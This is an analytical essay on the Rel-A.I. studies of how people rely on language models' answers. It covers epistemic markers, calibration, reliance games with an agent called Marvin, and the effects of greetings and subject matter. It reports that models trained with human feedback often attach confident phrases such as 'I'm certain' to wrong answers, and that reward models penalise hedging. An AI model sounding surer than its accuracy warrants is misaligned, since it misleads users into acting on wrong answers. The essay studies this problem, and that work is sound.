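# Rel-A.I.: measuring how far people rely on what language models say

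## Calibration, reliance and the earlier studies of what models say

Rel-A.I. (pronounced "rely") is a method for evaluating language models by whether people rely on their answers. It shows a person an answer and records whether they rely on it or choose to look the matter up, whereas most tests compare answers with the truth. Kaitlyn Zhou, Jena Hwang, Xiang Ren, Nouha Dziri, Dan Jurafsky and Maarten Sap developed it while working at Stanford University, the University of Southern California, Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. They posted the preprint, *Rel-A.I.* (2024), on 10 July 2024 and revised it on 3 October. The preprint describes three experiments with 50 new participants each, and the published version, *REL-A.I.* (2025), reports nine user studies with 450 participants. The published version appeared at NAACL, the conference of the Americas chapter of the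 Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and was named runner-up for best paper (NAACL, 2025).

The method grew out of two earlier papers on the language of certainty in models. Jurafsky, of Stanford, was Zhou's doctoral adviser and co-wrote both the 2023 paper and Rel-A.I., according to Zhou's list of publications. He did not co-write the second earlier paper, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou, Hwang, Ren and Sap, but he is thanked for feedback in its acknowledgements.

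### Markers, reliance and calibration

An epistemic marker is a phrase that shows how sure a speaker is. A strengthener marks high certainty ("Undoubtedly it's"), a weakener marks uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"), and a moderate marker, which Rel-A.I. calls a "weakened strengthener", lies in between ("I'm pretty sure it's"). An answer with no marker ("The answer is") is a plain statement. The classification varies slightly between papers. For example, "I think" is a weakener in the 2023 study but a moderate marker in Rel-A.I.

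A participant relies on an answer by using it instead of looking the matter up, and the reliance rate is the share of cases in which participants do this. Over-reliance means relying on a wrong answer. Reliance differs from trust, which is a state of mind. A person in a hurry may use an answer without much trusting it, and a careful person may check an answer despite trusting it. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues chose to measure reliance because it is an action that an experimenter can observe directly.

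Calibration is the match between confidence and how often a model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives its confidence as 90%, and 45 of those answers (75%) are right. On the other 40 it gives 50%, and 20 are right. The low-confidence answers are perfectly calibrated and the high-confidence ones are overconfident by 15 percentage points. Researchers often reduce such gaps to one number, the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

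ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here N is the number of answers and n_k is the number in group k. The example gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A perfect score is 0.

The confidence in that formula can be the probability a model assigns internally to its answer or a percentage it writes out. Linguistic calibration applies the same standard to confidence expressed in words, which is harder to score because "I'm fairly sure" has no agreed percentage and listeners interpret it very differently. One solution is to match phrases to levels of internal confidence in advance. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) did this in an experiment with human participants, using phrases such as "I am not sure the answer is A" when a model's internal confidence was low.

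### What markers in a prompt do to a model's answers

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), the earliest of the three papers, tested how models respond when a prompt contains an epistemic marker such as "I think". For example, "What is the capital of France?" became "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and the model supplied the next words. The study had no human participants deciding whether to believe the answers.

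To choose the markers, they drew on linguistic research going back to the 1970s. Weakeners include plausibility shields, which lower the speaker's commitment ("I think", "I believe"). Strengtheners include boosters ("I am certain") and factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. A person can therefore believe, but not realize, that Madrid is the capital of France. Evidential markers give the source of a claim ("Wikipedia says it's") and can signal either certainty or doubt. They assembled 50 templates from the literature, their own suggestions and those of paid online workers, and attached each one to every question. They used 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a fan archive of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and 53 on capital cities. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared in the first ten tokens (words or pieces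 of words) that the model produced.

GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, answered less accurately when the prompt expressed confidence. Its average accuracy was 47% after weakeners, which express doubt, and 40% after strengtheners, which express certainty. On the same TriviaQA questions, "I'm certain it's" gave 42% and "I would need to double check but maybe it's" gave 56%. Accuracy varied most on the questions about capitals, where "We realize it's" brought it down to 14% while many other templates scored 100%. Factive verbs, such as "realize", accounted for much of the loss in accuracy. A few markers gave better results than the question alone. On TriviaQA, "Online says it's" reached 66%, compared with 63% with no marker.

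Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five more models. The accuracies for three of the six were as follows.

| Marker in the prompt | GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 39.2% | 58.9% | 79.3% |
| Hedges | 46.8% | 64.2% | 82.2% |
| Factive verbs | 34.7% | 55.5% | 77.1% |
| Other verbs | 46.8% | 64.1% | 82.1% |
| Evidentials | 44.9% | 64.0% | 82.0% |
| No evidential | 43.3% | 60.1% | 79.9% |

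Hedges did better than boosters on every model except the smallest, GPT-3 Ada, where boosters did slightly better. The gap between them was 7.6 points for GPT-3 but only 2.9 for GPT-4, so I would not assume that a 2026 model still behaves this way to any degree that matters.

It is not clear why certainty lowers accuracy. Models do worse on text that they find improbable, but the improbability of a template had almost no correlation with its accuracy (−0.03), which counts against rare or awkward phrasing as the cause. There is also little support for the idea that weakeners raise the probability of the right answer. Among the questions GPT-3 got right, that probability was slightly lower after weakeners on three of the four sets (53% against 55% on TriviaQA, for example), though weakeners produced more right answers and so may have let harder questions into the average. On all four sets,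 probability was spread more evenly over the runner-up answers after weakeners, as measured by entropy. This describes the shift in the model's output but doesn't fully explain why accuracy rose.

Their own explanation is based on the training data. They searched the Pile, a large public collection of text for training models, and counted phrases in the part that comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers, at 436 times per million words compared with 222 in questions. People asking for help write "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the solution write "I think this should work for you". A model trained on such pages may have learned to associate sure-sounding phrases with people who don't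 know the answer.

The same reading fits the results for numbers. When the authors put percentages into the prompt, accuracy usually peaked when the stated figure was between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. "I'm 90% sure it's" led to a right answer only 57% of the time on TriviaQA. The expected calibration error ran from 0.30 to 0.50, although the experimenters, not the model, chose the confidence levels. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from the Pile, only three expressed complete certainty. Forty-four appeared with a negation, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". This evidence is a correlation between a corpus and a behaviour. Nobody retrained a model on altered text to see whether the effect went away, and the authors only suggest that models mimic human usage.

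### How models mark their own answers

Chatbot users see markers in the model's output. *Navigating the Grey Area* ends with a warning that people already rely too heavily on AI advice, and that training a model to produce expressions of certainty could make this worse. The 2024 paper examined what models were actually producing.

For *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang, Ren and Sap tested nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families between June and November 2023. They took 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question and 57 subjects, and put each to every model with 49 prompts, for 125,244 queries in total. One prompt was the bare question. Eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked the model to include its level of certainty, and 16 asked for both. They then read samples of the output and wrote search patterns for the markers they found,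 repeating the process six times until the patterns were more than 90% accurate. They ended up with 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

When given only the question, the models used markers in just 5% of their answers. The share rose to 16% with step-by-step reasoning and to 65% when the prompt explicitly asked for certainty. Averaged over every prompt except the bare question, 20% of answers had strengtheners and 14% had weakeners. By subtraction, about another 23% had something in between, which agrees with what Rel-A.I. says about moderate markers being the kind models produce most. Six of the nine models clearly favoured strengtheners. Claude-2 was closer to balance, and two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, leaned towards weakeners.

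Strengtheners such as "I'm certain" were poor guides to whether an answer was right. The overconfidence rate, meaning the share of answers with strengtheners that are wrong, was 47%. The markers did carry some information, since answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, while blind guessing would score 25%. The overconfidence rate pools weak and strong models on hard exam questions, and most of the markers appeared because a prompt had asked for them, so it is not an estimate of how often a chatbot in ordinary use was confidently wrong.

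The authors traced the habit to a late stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and further training steers the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Models from before this stage produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while models that had been through it produced more strengtheners. An open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project also favoured strengtheners over weakeners. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

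The preference data behind that reward model are more ambiguous. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the answers that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so the annotators showed no general preference for certainty. But in head-to-head pairs, they chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty and that training passes this bias on.

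I find the evidence that reward models penalise hedging stronger than the evidence that annotators are biased against it. The differences in the annotators' data are small, one of the four datasets is synthetic, and the comparison does not control for the quality of the answers. If hedged answers are more often wrong, as they were in this paper's MMLU results, an annotator who cared only about correctness would also reject them more often. Still, a reward model trained on such data will penalise hedging whatever the annotators' reasons were, and the scores show a heavy penalty.

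### The position in 2026

These results describe models that have long since been replaced. The best recent evidence on markers comes from *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), which covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. Its standard is easier to meet than that of the earlier papers. A model may not use "perhaps" to mean what a human reader takes it to mean, but if the word consistently goes with one level of internal confidence, the reader could learn what it means in that model's output.

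To check this, they estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and counting how many of the new responses contradicted the sentence. If two in ten do, the confidence is 0.8. Averaging this over all the sentences that contain a marker gives the marker's value for that model and task. Within a single task, the values predicted the model's actual confidence fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions. On a different task, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The values were also close together, so different markers indicated much the same confidence.

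Most models kept their markers in roughly the same order from task to task, but much of that order came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences from the ranking, the rank correlation across tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. So a reader seems able to learn something from whether a model hedges, but rather little from which hedge it uses. One limitation of their measure is that it counts a model as confident if it repeats the same mistake every time.

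A related weakness is that models guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose main index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed rather than declined, out of those it did not answer correctly. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Accuracy counts only right answers, so a user cannot tell from that ranking how the model behaves when it doesn't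 know the answer. The hallucination rate measures how often it guesses in such cases, but not how sure its wrong answers sound.

### Whether calibration is enough

Rel-A.I. argues that models might still be unsafe to use even if developers fixed all of this and every "I'm certain" matched the model's actual chance of being right. Calibration measures how well a model's words match the facts, but harm comes when a person acts on a wrong answer, and that depends on how the person interprets the words. If a greeting, the subject, or the model's usual tone changes how people interpret an identical phrase, as the Rel-A.I. experiments set out to test, then two models with the same calibration score can lead their users into different numbers of mistakes, and comparing the models' words with the facts won't reveal the difference.

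A reliance rate is also incomplete on its own. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. One person relies on exactly those 70. Another picks 70 at random, and so on average accepts 21 wrong answers and needlessly looks up 21 right ones. Both have a reliance rate of 70%. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that adding explanations to a model's answers made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while providing sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. A reliance rate alone would record the first effect as a rise without showing whether people were better or worse off.

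Rel-A.I. moved some way towards this position between versions. The abstract of the 2024 preprint dismisses "simple calibration" and says that evaluation should "instead" focus on what people do. The published abstract says that it should "also" do so, and presents the method as "complementing existing calibration evaluations". The weaker claim is better, because what matters is how often people rely on wrong answers, and estimating that takes both measurements. In the 2024 experiments, participants relied on nearly 90% of strengtheners, and in the same paper 47% of the models' answers with strengtheners were wrong. If both rates held for the same questions, which they need not, people would rely on about 42 wrong answers in every 100 confident ones.

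## The trivia game that measures reliance

The Rel-A.I. game comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, in which Zhou and colleagues tested how models mark their answers and then ran experiments on how people respond to those markers. They adapted a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which participants classified shapes with an AI's advice. Zhou's participants instead answered questions about capital cities with help from an agent called Marvin. The questions were the hardest ones on Sporcle, an online trivia site, so participants would have to rely more on Marvin's wording than on their own knowledge.

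### The first experiments with Marvin

In the control setting, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the start of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on 89% of answers with strengtheners and 9.5% of those with weakeners. They also relied on 86% of plain statements, so they treated an answer with no marker almost like a confident one. This is worrying because the models rarely used markers unless a prompt asked for them.

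Moderate markers divided people. The reliance rate was 44% for "I think it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The figures for single phrases are rough. Nearly all of them are multiples of 4%, the pattern you would get from one judgement from each of 25 people, and with that sample one person changing their mind would shift a phrase's rate by four points. "It is likely it's" had a rate of 68%, higher than the 56% for "It's very likely it's", even though the second phrase expresses more confidence. "I am not confident, maybe it's" appears twice in the results, at 0% and 8%, and the same phrase with "I'm" reached 20%. The averages over dozens of phrases are much steadier than the order of any two neighbouring phrases.

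Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each with feedback. These players saw Marvin's whole answer, made their choice, and then saw the result and their score. Half the answers were wrong, and each wrong one named the country's largest city other than the capital. In the calibrated version, Marvin used strengtheners for right answers and weakeners for wrong ones. Players learned this within about 20 rounds, after which they relied on 99% of answers with strengtheners and about 1% of those with weakeners. Over the whole game, they made the right choice 97% of the time.

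In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners among the first 20 questions and was calibrated for the other 30. Players made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones, although by then following the markers would have given a perfect score. In the underconfident version, Marvin attached weakeners to five right answers instead. Players made the right choice only 66% of the time in the early rounds, but 98% in the later ones. A few confident mistakes seem to affect players' choices for longer than a few unnecessary weakeners do.

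Zhou and colleagues also report that the overconfident Marvin made people misread weakeners. Players relied on them 9% of the time, compared with 3% "in the control setting". But the control figure elsewhere in the paper is 9.5%, so it isn't clear that anything changed. The experimenters also dropped the 20% of participants who performed worst, to exclude people who were clicking carelessly. Since performance was also the outcome they were measuring, this probably raised the scores, and it may have removed some of the players whom the overconfident Marvin misled most.

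### One round and what it rewards

Rel-A.I. combines the hidden answers of the control setting with the scoring of the later games. A participant reads a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", which cuts off before the answer. The participant can rely on the agent's hidden answer or say that they will look it up later. They gain a point for relying on a right answer, lose a point for relying on a wrong one, and score zero for choosing to look it up.

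Let p be the probability that the hidden answer is right. The expected score from relying is then

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is above one half. Relying on an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.8 points on average, while relying on one with a 30% chance loses 0.4. A participant who wants points should rely on an answer whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong.

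The reliance rate differs from the confidence people attach to a phrase. If 52% of people rely on "I'm pretty sure it's", this suggests that about half of them put the answer's chance of being right above 50%, whether at 51% or 95%. A greeting that raised everyone's estimate from 60% to 90% would leave the rate unchanged, while one that raised it from 49% to 51% would take the rate from 0% to 100%. The game is therefore most sensitive to moderate markers, where many people are probably close to the threshold, and rather insensitive to strengtheners, which nearly everyone accepts anyway.

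The game's threshold of one half comes from its scoring. In ordinary life, looking something up usually gets you the right answer but takes time. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and checking always finds the right answer but has a time penalty of c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, relying on it earns 2p − 1 points on average and checking earns 1 − c, so relying is better only if p is greater than 1 − c/2. If checking is quick, say c = 0.2, relying is better only for answers that are more than 90% likely to be right. The game's threshold corresponds to c = 1, where the penalty for checking equals the value of a right answer. I wouldn't expect reliance rates from the game to carry over to settings where a search takes ten seconds or a mistake is far worse than losing a point.

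### Markers, agents and participants

Zhou and colleagues chose phrases that deployed models had produced in the earlier study and edited them for consistency. The most frequent were "I think" (55,523 occurrences) and "I'm not sure" (52,995). The most common strengthener, "I know", occurred 6,420 times. Someone testing a particular model could instead use the phrases that model produces most often.

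Rel-A.I. leaves plain statements out of the game on the grounds that people nearly always rely on them, so their choices would reveal little. This is sensible if the aim is to detect the effect of context, since a rate near 100% has little room to rise. But it means the game excludes the most common type of answer in the earlier tests with bare questions.

Each participant plays with several agents in one sitting. People differ widely in how they read phrases such as "I think", but each person is fairly consistent, so Zhou and colleagues compare each participant's choices across agents. Suppose one person relies on 10 of 20 moderate markers from a neutral agent and 12 of 20 from a friendly one, while a more cautious person relies on 2 and 4. Their reliance rates are 40 percentage points apart, but both rates are 10 points higher with the friendly agent. If each person had met only one agent,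 detecting that difference would take a much larger sample because people vary so much.

The preprint's three experiments divide the markers as follows.

| What varies | Agents | Strengtheners per agent | Moderate markers per agent | Weakeners per agent | Choices per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual confidence | 2 | 10 or 0 | 20 | 0 or 10 | 60 |
| Name and warmth | 3 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 90 |
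| Subject | 5 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 90 |

More than half of every agent's replies use moderate markers, because the experimenters expected context to affect these most. In the experiments on confidence and warmth, all the agents answer the same questions, so a difference between them can't come from one agent getting easier questions. The order of agents and phrases is random.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that using several agents helps participants form a separate impression of each one, which matters because they want to measure how people respond to a whole system. But the contrast between agents may produce some of the effect. A participant who meets a neutral agent and a friendly one on the same 30 questions will almost certainly notice the difference, and may guess what the experiment is about. Someone who uses a single assistant at home has no such comparison. Giving each agent to a different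 group would show how much of the effect remains without the contrast, but it would need many more people.

After the game, participants rate each agent's warmth, competence and humanlikeness on five-point scales. The humanlikeness scale runs from an "autogenerated response" to "something a friend or I would say". Participants also choose whether they would play another round alone or with the agent. Researchers can use these answers to see whether an agent that people rely on more also seems friendlier or more able, but they can't establish that the impression caused the reliance, because participants answer after they have decided whether to rely on the agent.

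Zhou and colleagues recruited the 50 participants for each experiment through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, between January and June 2024. They were English speakers in the United States with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rating of at least 97%.

### Reliance without right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines under-reliance, the counterpart of over-reliance, as rejecting correct advice. Some researchers ask people for their own answer first, then count how often they switch from a wrong answer to a right one on the AI's advice. Rel-A.I. records neither whether the answers people accept are correct nor what they would have answered alone, so its reliance rate measures only how willing people are to act on a phrase.

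Zhou and colleagues hid the answers to stop participants from using their own knowledge. This isolates the effect of the phrase well, but it removes a check that people have in real use. Someone who asks for the capital of France and reads "I'm certain it's Lyon" will probably ignore the certainty. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, by Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, proposes an exercise that tests whether people can recognise mistakes in AI advice. Rel-A.I. can't test this because its participants don't see the answers.

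Even with visible answers, counting accepted mistakes is not quite enough. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definition mixes up two problems: judging how likely the AI is to be right, and deciding what to do given that judgement. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own:

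γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

They then work out how much an ideally rational person with the same information would rely on the advice to get the highest expected payoff. Relying more than that is over-reliance, and relying less is under-reliance. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove over-reliance, because a rational person will sometimes follow good advice that turns out to be wrong.

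Their method also separates two kinds of loss. It can be adapted to the trivia game by replacing the person's own answer with looking up. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 60 with strengtheners (80% right) and 40 with weakeners (30% right). The best policy that uses only the markers is to rely on the 60 and look up the rest, for an expected 36 points. A player who relies on 55 strengtheners and 25 weakeners expects 33 − 10 = 23 points. The best way to rely 80 times is to take all 60 strengtheners and 20 weakeners, for an expected 28 points. Of the 13 points lost, 8 come from relying too often (reliance loss) and 5 from relying on some weakeners in place of strengtheners (discrimination loss).

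Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the most that the extra information could add. Here, a player who ignored the markers would do best by always relying, which scores 20 points, so the markers can add up to 16. The reliance loss is 8/16 = 0.5, and the discrimination loss is 5/16, or about 0.31.

The distinction changes the interpretation of some experiments. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations did not improve results because people over-relied on the AI. Participants did rely on it more than was optimal, but that accounted for little of the lost payoff, most of which came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

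The same reasoning casts doubt on part of the Marvin experiment. In the first 20 overconfident rounds, 66% of the strengtheners were right, and Zhou and colleagues call players over-reliant because they accepted 73% of the wrong ones. But at 66%, relying on a strengthener still gained about a third of a point on average, so a player with only the marker to go on should have accepted every one. Players accepted 81%, so on the decision-theoretic view they relied on them too little, if anything. The lasting drop in later rounds is better evidence of harm.

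Rel-A.I. alone doesn't provide enough data for this calculation, because it doesn't record participants' own answers or how often a real model is right when it uses each phrase.

### Low stakes and single turns

Participants know that their score does not affect their pay, which is at least $15 an hour. Zhou and colleagues call the task "self-incentivized" because the game is supposed to be engaging enough that people try to win anyway. The 97% accuracy in the calibrated Marvin game suggests that many did, even allowing for the excluded participants. But losing a point is a very mild penalty, and people might check more carefully if a mistake cost them money, or less carefully when they are busy and looking something up is a nuisance. In the 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the harms will probably differ for users of deployed systems.

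A participant also can't ask an agent why it is pretty sure, request a source, or object to an answer. They may see 30 replies from the same agent and form an impression of it, but every exchange ends after one reply. Zhou and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work, along with other languages and cultures, open-ended questions, and spoken answers.

Multi-turn evaluation can capture effects that don't appear in any single reply. A user who gets several good answers may stop checking and then accept a bad one that they would have caught at the start. A test of isolated replies would miss this. It would also exaggerate the problem of mistakes concealed in a first reply, since a follow-up question may expose them. Rel-A.I. captures a little of what happens over multiple turns, since impressions can build up over a session, but an agent's replies never depend on what the participant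 has said.

Longer conversations are harder to experiment on because when people can write what they like, each sees different text, which makes it difficult to attribute a difference in reliance to a particular greeting or phrase. Logs of real chats are more natural, but researchers can seldom tell from them what caused a choice or whether the user checked the answer afterwards. Simulated users are easy to run, but someone has to verify that they behave like people. The short game is less realistic but gives researchers more control, which is a reasonable trade when the question is whether changing one feature of an agent changes what people do.

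## What greetings, a model's usual confidence and the subject do to reliance

Participants relied on the same epistemic markers at different rates depending on whether the agent greeted them, how confident it usually sounded and what subject the question was about. Most of the average differences were under ten percentage points. The published abstract gives a much larger figure for greetings, 30%, but that figure compares users with one another rather than comparing agents. The July 2024 preprint and its October revision describe different greeting experiments, but both include the results on usual confidence and subject.

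### Greetings

In the July experiment, participants answered geography questions with three agents called Agent37821, Gordon and Marvin. Marvin began a random half of its replies with "I'm happy to help!" Zhou and colleagues reported these reliance rates and ratings.

| | Agent37821 | Gordon | Marvin | Marvin, greeted replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 86.4% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
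| Moderate markers | 47.4% | 49.3% | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| Weakeners | 6.4% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Perceived warmth (out of 5) | 2.53 | 2.68 | 3.46 | |
| Perceived competence (out of 5) | 2.95 | 3.05 | 3.07 | |
| Would play again with the agent | 46.6% | 47.6% | 52.3% | |

The greeting made Marvin seem much warmer than Gordon but hardly any more competent. Zhou and colleagues note that the gain in warmth didn't come with a loss in perceived competence, although it often does when people judge other people.

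The text of Rel-A.I. doesn't quite match the table. It reports that participants relied on 57% of Marvin's moderate markers, against 44% and 47% for the other two agents. But 57% is the rate only for replies with a greeting, and 44% isn't in the table. The text also states that a human name made no significant difference to reliance and, a few sentences later, that people relied on Gordon significantly more than on the anonymous agent.

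If exactly half of Marvin's moderate replies had a greeting, people must have relied on the other half about 48% of the time to bring the average down to the 52.7% in the table. That is slightly below Gordon's rate. The same arithmetic gives about 87% for Marvin's ungreeted strengtheners and 7% for its ungreeted weakeners, both also below Gordon's rates. So the greeting seems to have raised reliance on the reply it was attached to, and there is no sign that it raised reliance on the agent's other replies. Zhou and colleagues describe warmth as affecting interpretation "at a system-level", which fits the warmth ratings better than it fits people's choices.

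Marvin and Gordon differed in name as well as greeting, so the July comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two. The October version compares agents that differed only in their greeting. Perceived warmth rose by 33.21% and perceived competence by 8.13%, but reliance rose by only 1.68%. If that figure is in percentage points, people relied on between one and two more answers in every 100, or less than one more if it is a relative increase from a rate of 50%.

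### Where the 30% comes from

The October version also contains the 30% figure. Zhou and colleagues found that users who rated the agent as more competent relied on it about 30% more.

The 1.68% is an experimental effect. The experimenters decided which agent had the greeting and kept everything else the same, so a difference in reliance beyond chance must come from the greeting. They didn't control how competent participants found an agent, so the link between competence ratings and reliance could have other causes. People who gave high ratings may have been more trusting of technology, or less sure of their own geography, and would have relied more on any agent. Because the ratings came after the game, someone who had just accepted 20 answers from an agent also had a reason to call it competent.

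The July preprint makes a similar comparison for warmth, with reliance rising from 35% to 64% as perceived warmth increased and a correlation of 0.97. That correlation appears to use the average reliance at each level of the warmth scale, which hides how much people who gave the same rating differ. The October version's regression gives a better idea of the relationship. Perceived competence explained 33% of the variance in reliance and warmth explained 7%. A single predictor that explains 7% of the variance has a correlation of only about 0.26 with the outcome.

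Correlations of that size are more typical. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a later study that Zhou and Sap co-wrote, speakers of African American English used one agent that wrote in their dialect and one that wrote in standard English. Satisfaction with the agent was the perception that correlated most strongly with reliance, at 0.29 and 0.38.

The regression also suggests why a greeting has so little effect on reliance. A greeting mainly changes perceived warmth, which is a weak predictor of reliance, and barely changes perceived competence, a better predictor.

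In the published abstract, Zhou and colleagues combine the two results into one causal claim, that greetings cause participants to see a model as more competent "and in turn, rely 30% more on their generations". This is a claim of mediation, in which the greeting changes an impression and the impression changes behaviour. The experiment supports only the first step. To support the second, researchers would have to change perceived competence separately, for example by randomly giving the same agent a good or bad track record, and check whether reliance on identical markers changed too. They could also collect ratings before the choices and fit a statistical model of the indirect path, but this would be valid only if nothing else affected both the rating and the choice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) fitted a mediation model to reliance in an experiment that varied an AI's warmth, and found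 no evidence of mediation.

Even if perceived competence caused all of the extra reliance, a greeting wouldn't produce a 30% rise. The average competence rating in the July experiment was about 3 out of 5, so an 8% increase is roughly a quarter of a point. If the 30% gap is in percentage points and separates users whose ratings were two to four points apart, each point of competence would add 7.5 to 15 percentage points of reliance, and a quarter of a point would add 2 to 4. The measured 1.68% is close to the bottom of that range. The abstract attributes the 30% difference to the greeting, but a difference that large would need a far larger change in how competent the agent seemed.

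### A model's usual confidence

In the experiment on usual confidence, both agents used moderate markers for 20 replies. For the other ten, the confident agent used strengtheners and the hesitant agent used weakeners.

People relied on moderate markers more when they came from the hesitant agent. The results table gives rates of 57.4% for the hesitant agent and 52.4% for the confident one, while the text gives 54% and 49%. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but the gap is five points either way. People probably relied more on the hesitant agent because they interpret a phrase by comparing it with what else the speaker says, so "I'm pretty sure" sounds more confident from an agent that usually hesitates than from one that is usually certain. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sebastian Schuster and Judith Degen, who found that listeners quickly adapt to how a particular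 person uses such words.

This happened even though participants thought less of the hesitant agent. They rated its competence at 2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the confident agent, and 39.8% would have played another round with it, compared with 74% for the confident one. Over all 30 replies, they relied on the confident agent about 67% of the time and on the hesitant one about 41%, because they accepted 95.2% of strengtheners and 9.6% of weakeners. So participants relied more overall on the agent they thought more competent, but relied on it less when it used the phrases that both agents shared. This is hard to explain if perceived competence simply makes people rely more on whatever a model says.

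The design can't show which agent caused the difference. The confident agent's strengtheners may have made its moderate markers look weak, or the hesitant agent's weakeners may have made the same markers look strong. A third agent with a balanced mix would have helped separate these explanations. The anonymous agent in the greeting experiment had such a mix, and people relied on it 47.4% of the time when it used moderate markers, less than for either agent here. But that experiment had different participants, and two groups of 50 can easily differ by five points.

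### How strong the evidence for the five-point gap is

Zhou and colleagues report the difference as t(1998) = −62.25, with p below 0.001. A t-statistic measures a difference in units of its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance. A value of 62 would leave practically no doubt that the difference is real, which is implausible for a gap of five points among 50 people. The following calculation uses only the reported figures and does not come from a published criticism.

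The test used bootstrap resampling with n = 1000. In a bootstrap, researchers draw many random samples from their data, allowing repeats within each sample, and calculate the reliance rate in each one. The spread of these rates estimates the standard error of the original rate. The 1998 in the reported result is the number of degrees of freedom, which for two groups is the total number of observations minus two. Since 1000 + 1000 − 2 = 1998, the test appears to have treated the 1,000 resampled rates for each agent as 1,000 separate observations.

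This shrinks the standard error a second time. If d is the gap between the agents and s is the spread of the resampled rates, assumed equal for both, the reported statistic is

t = d / (s × √(2/1000))

The spread s is already the standard error of one agent's rate, so the gap in standard errors should be

z = d / (s × √2) = t / √1000 = −62.25 / 31.6 ≈ −1.97

The gap is about two standard errors, so the p-value is close to 0.05. With 10,000 resamples, the same data would have given a t of about −197, even though participants would have answered no more questions.

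The corrected figure of two standard errors is rough. With a gap of five points, it implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for each agent, close to the 1.6 expected if all 1,000 choices per agent (50 people with 20 moderate markers each) were independent. They weren't, because every participant made 20 choices with each agent. A paired analysis, which averages each person's difference between the agents, often makes an effect clearer, so the real evidence may be stronger than two standard errors. It would be weaker if people reacted to the two agents in very different ways.

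The significance marks in the greeting results come from the same kind of test, so they deserve similar caution. If the choices are treated as independent, the difference between the anonymous agent and Gordon on moderate markers (47.4% against 49.3%) is less than one standard error, and the difference between Gordon and Marvin is about one and a half standard errors. The eight-point gap between Gordon's moderate replies and Marvin's greeted ones is about three standard errors, which makes it the best-supported result in that experiment.

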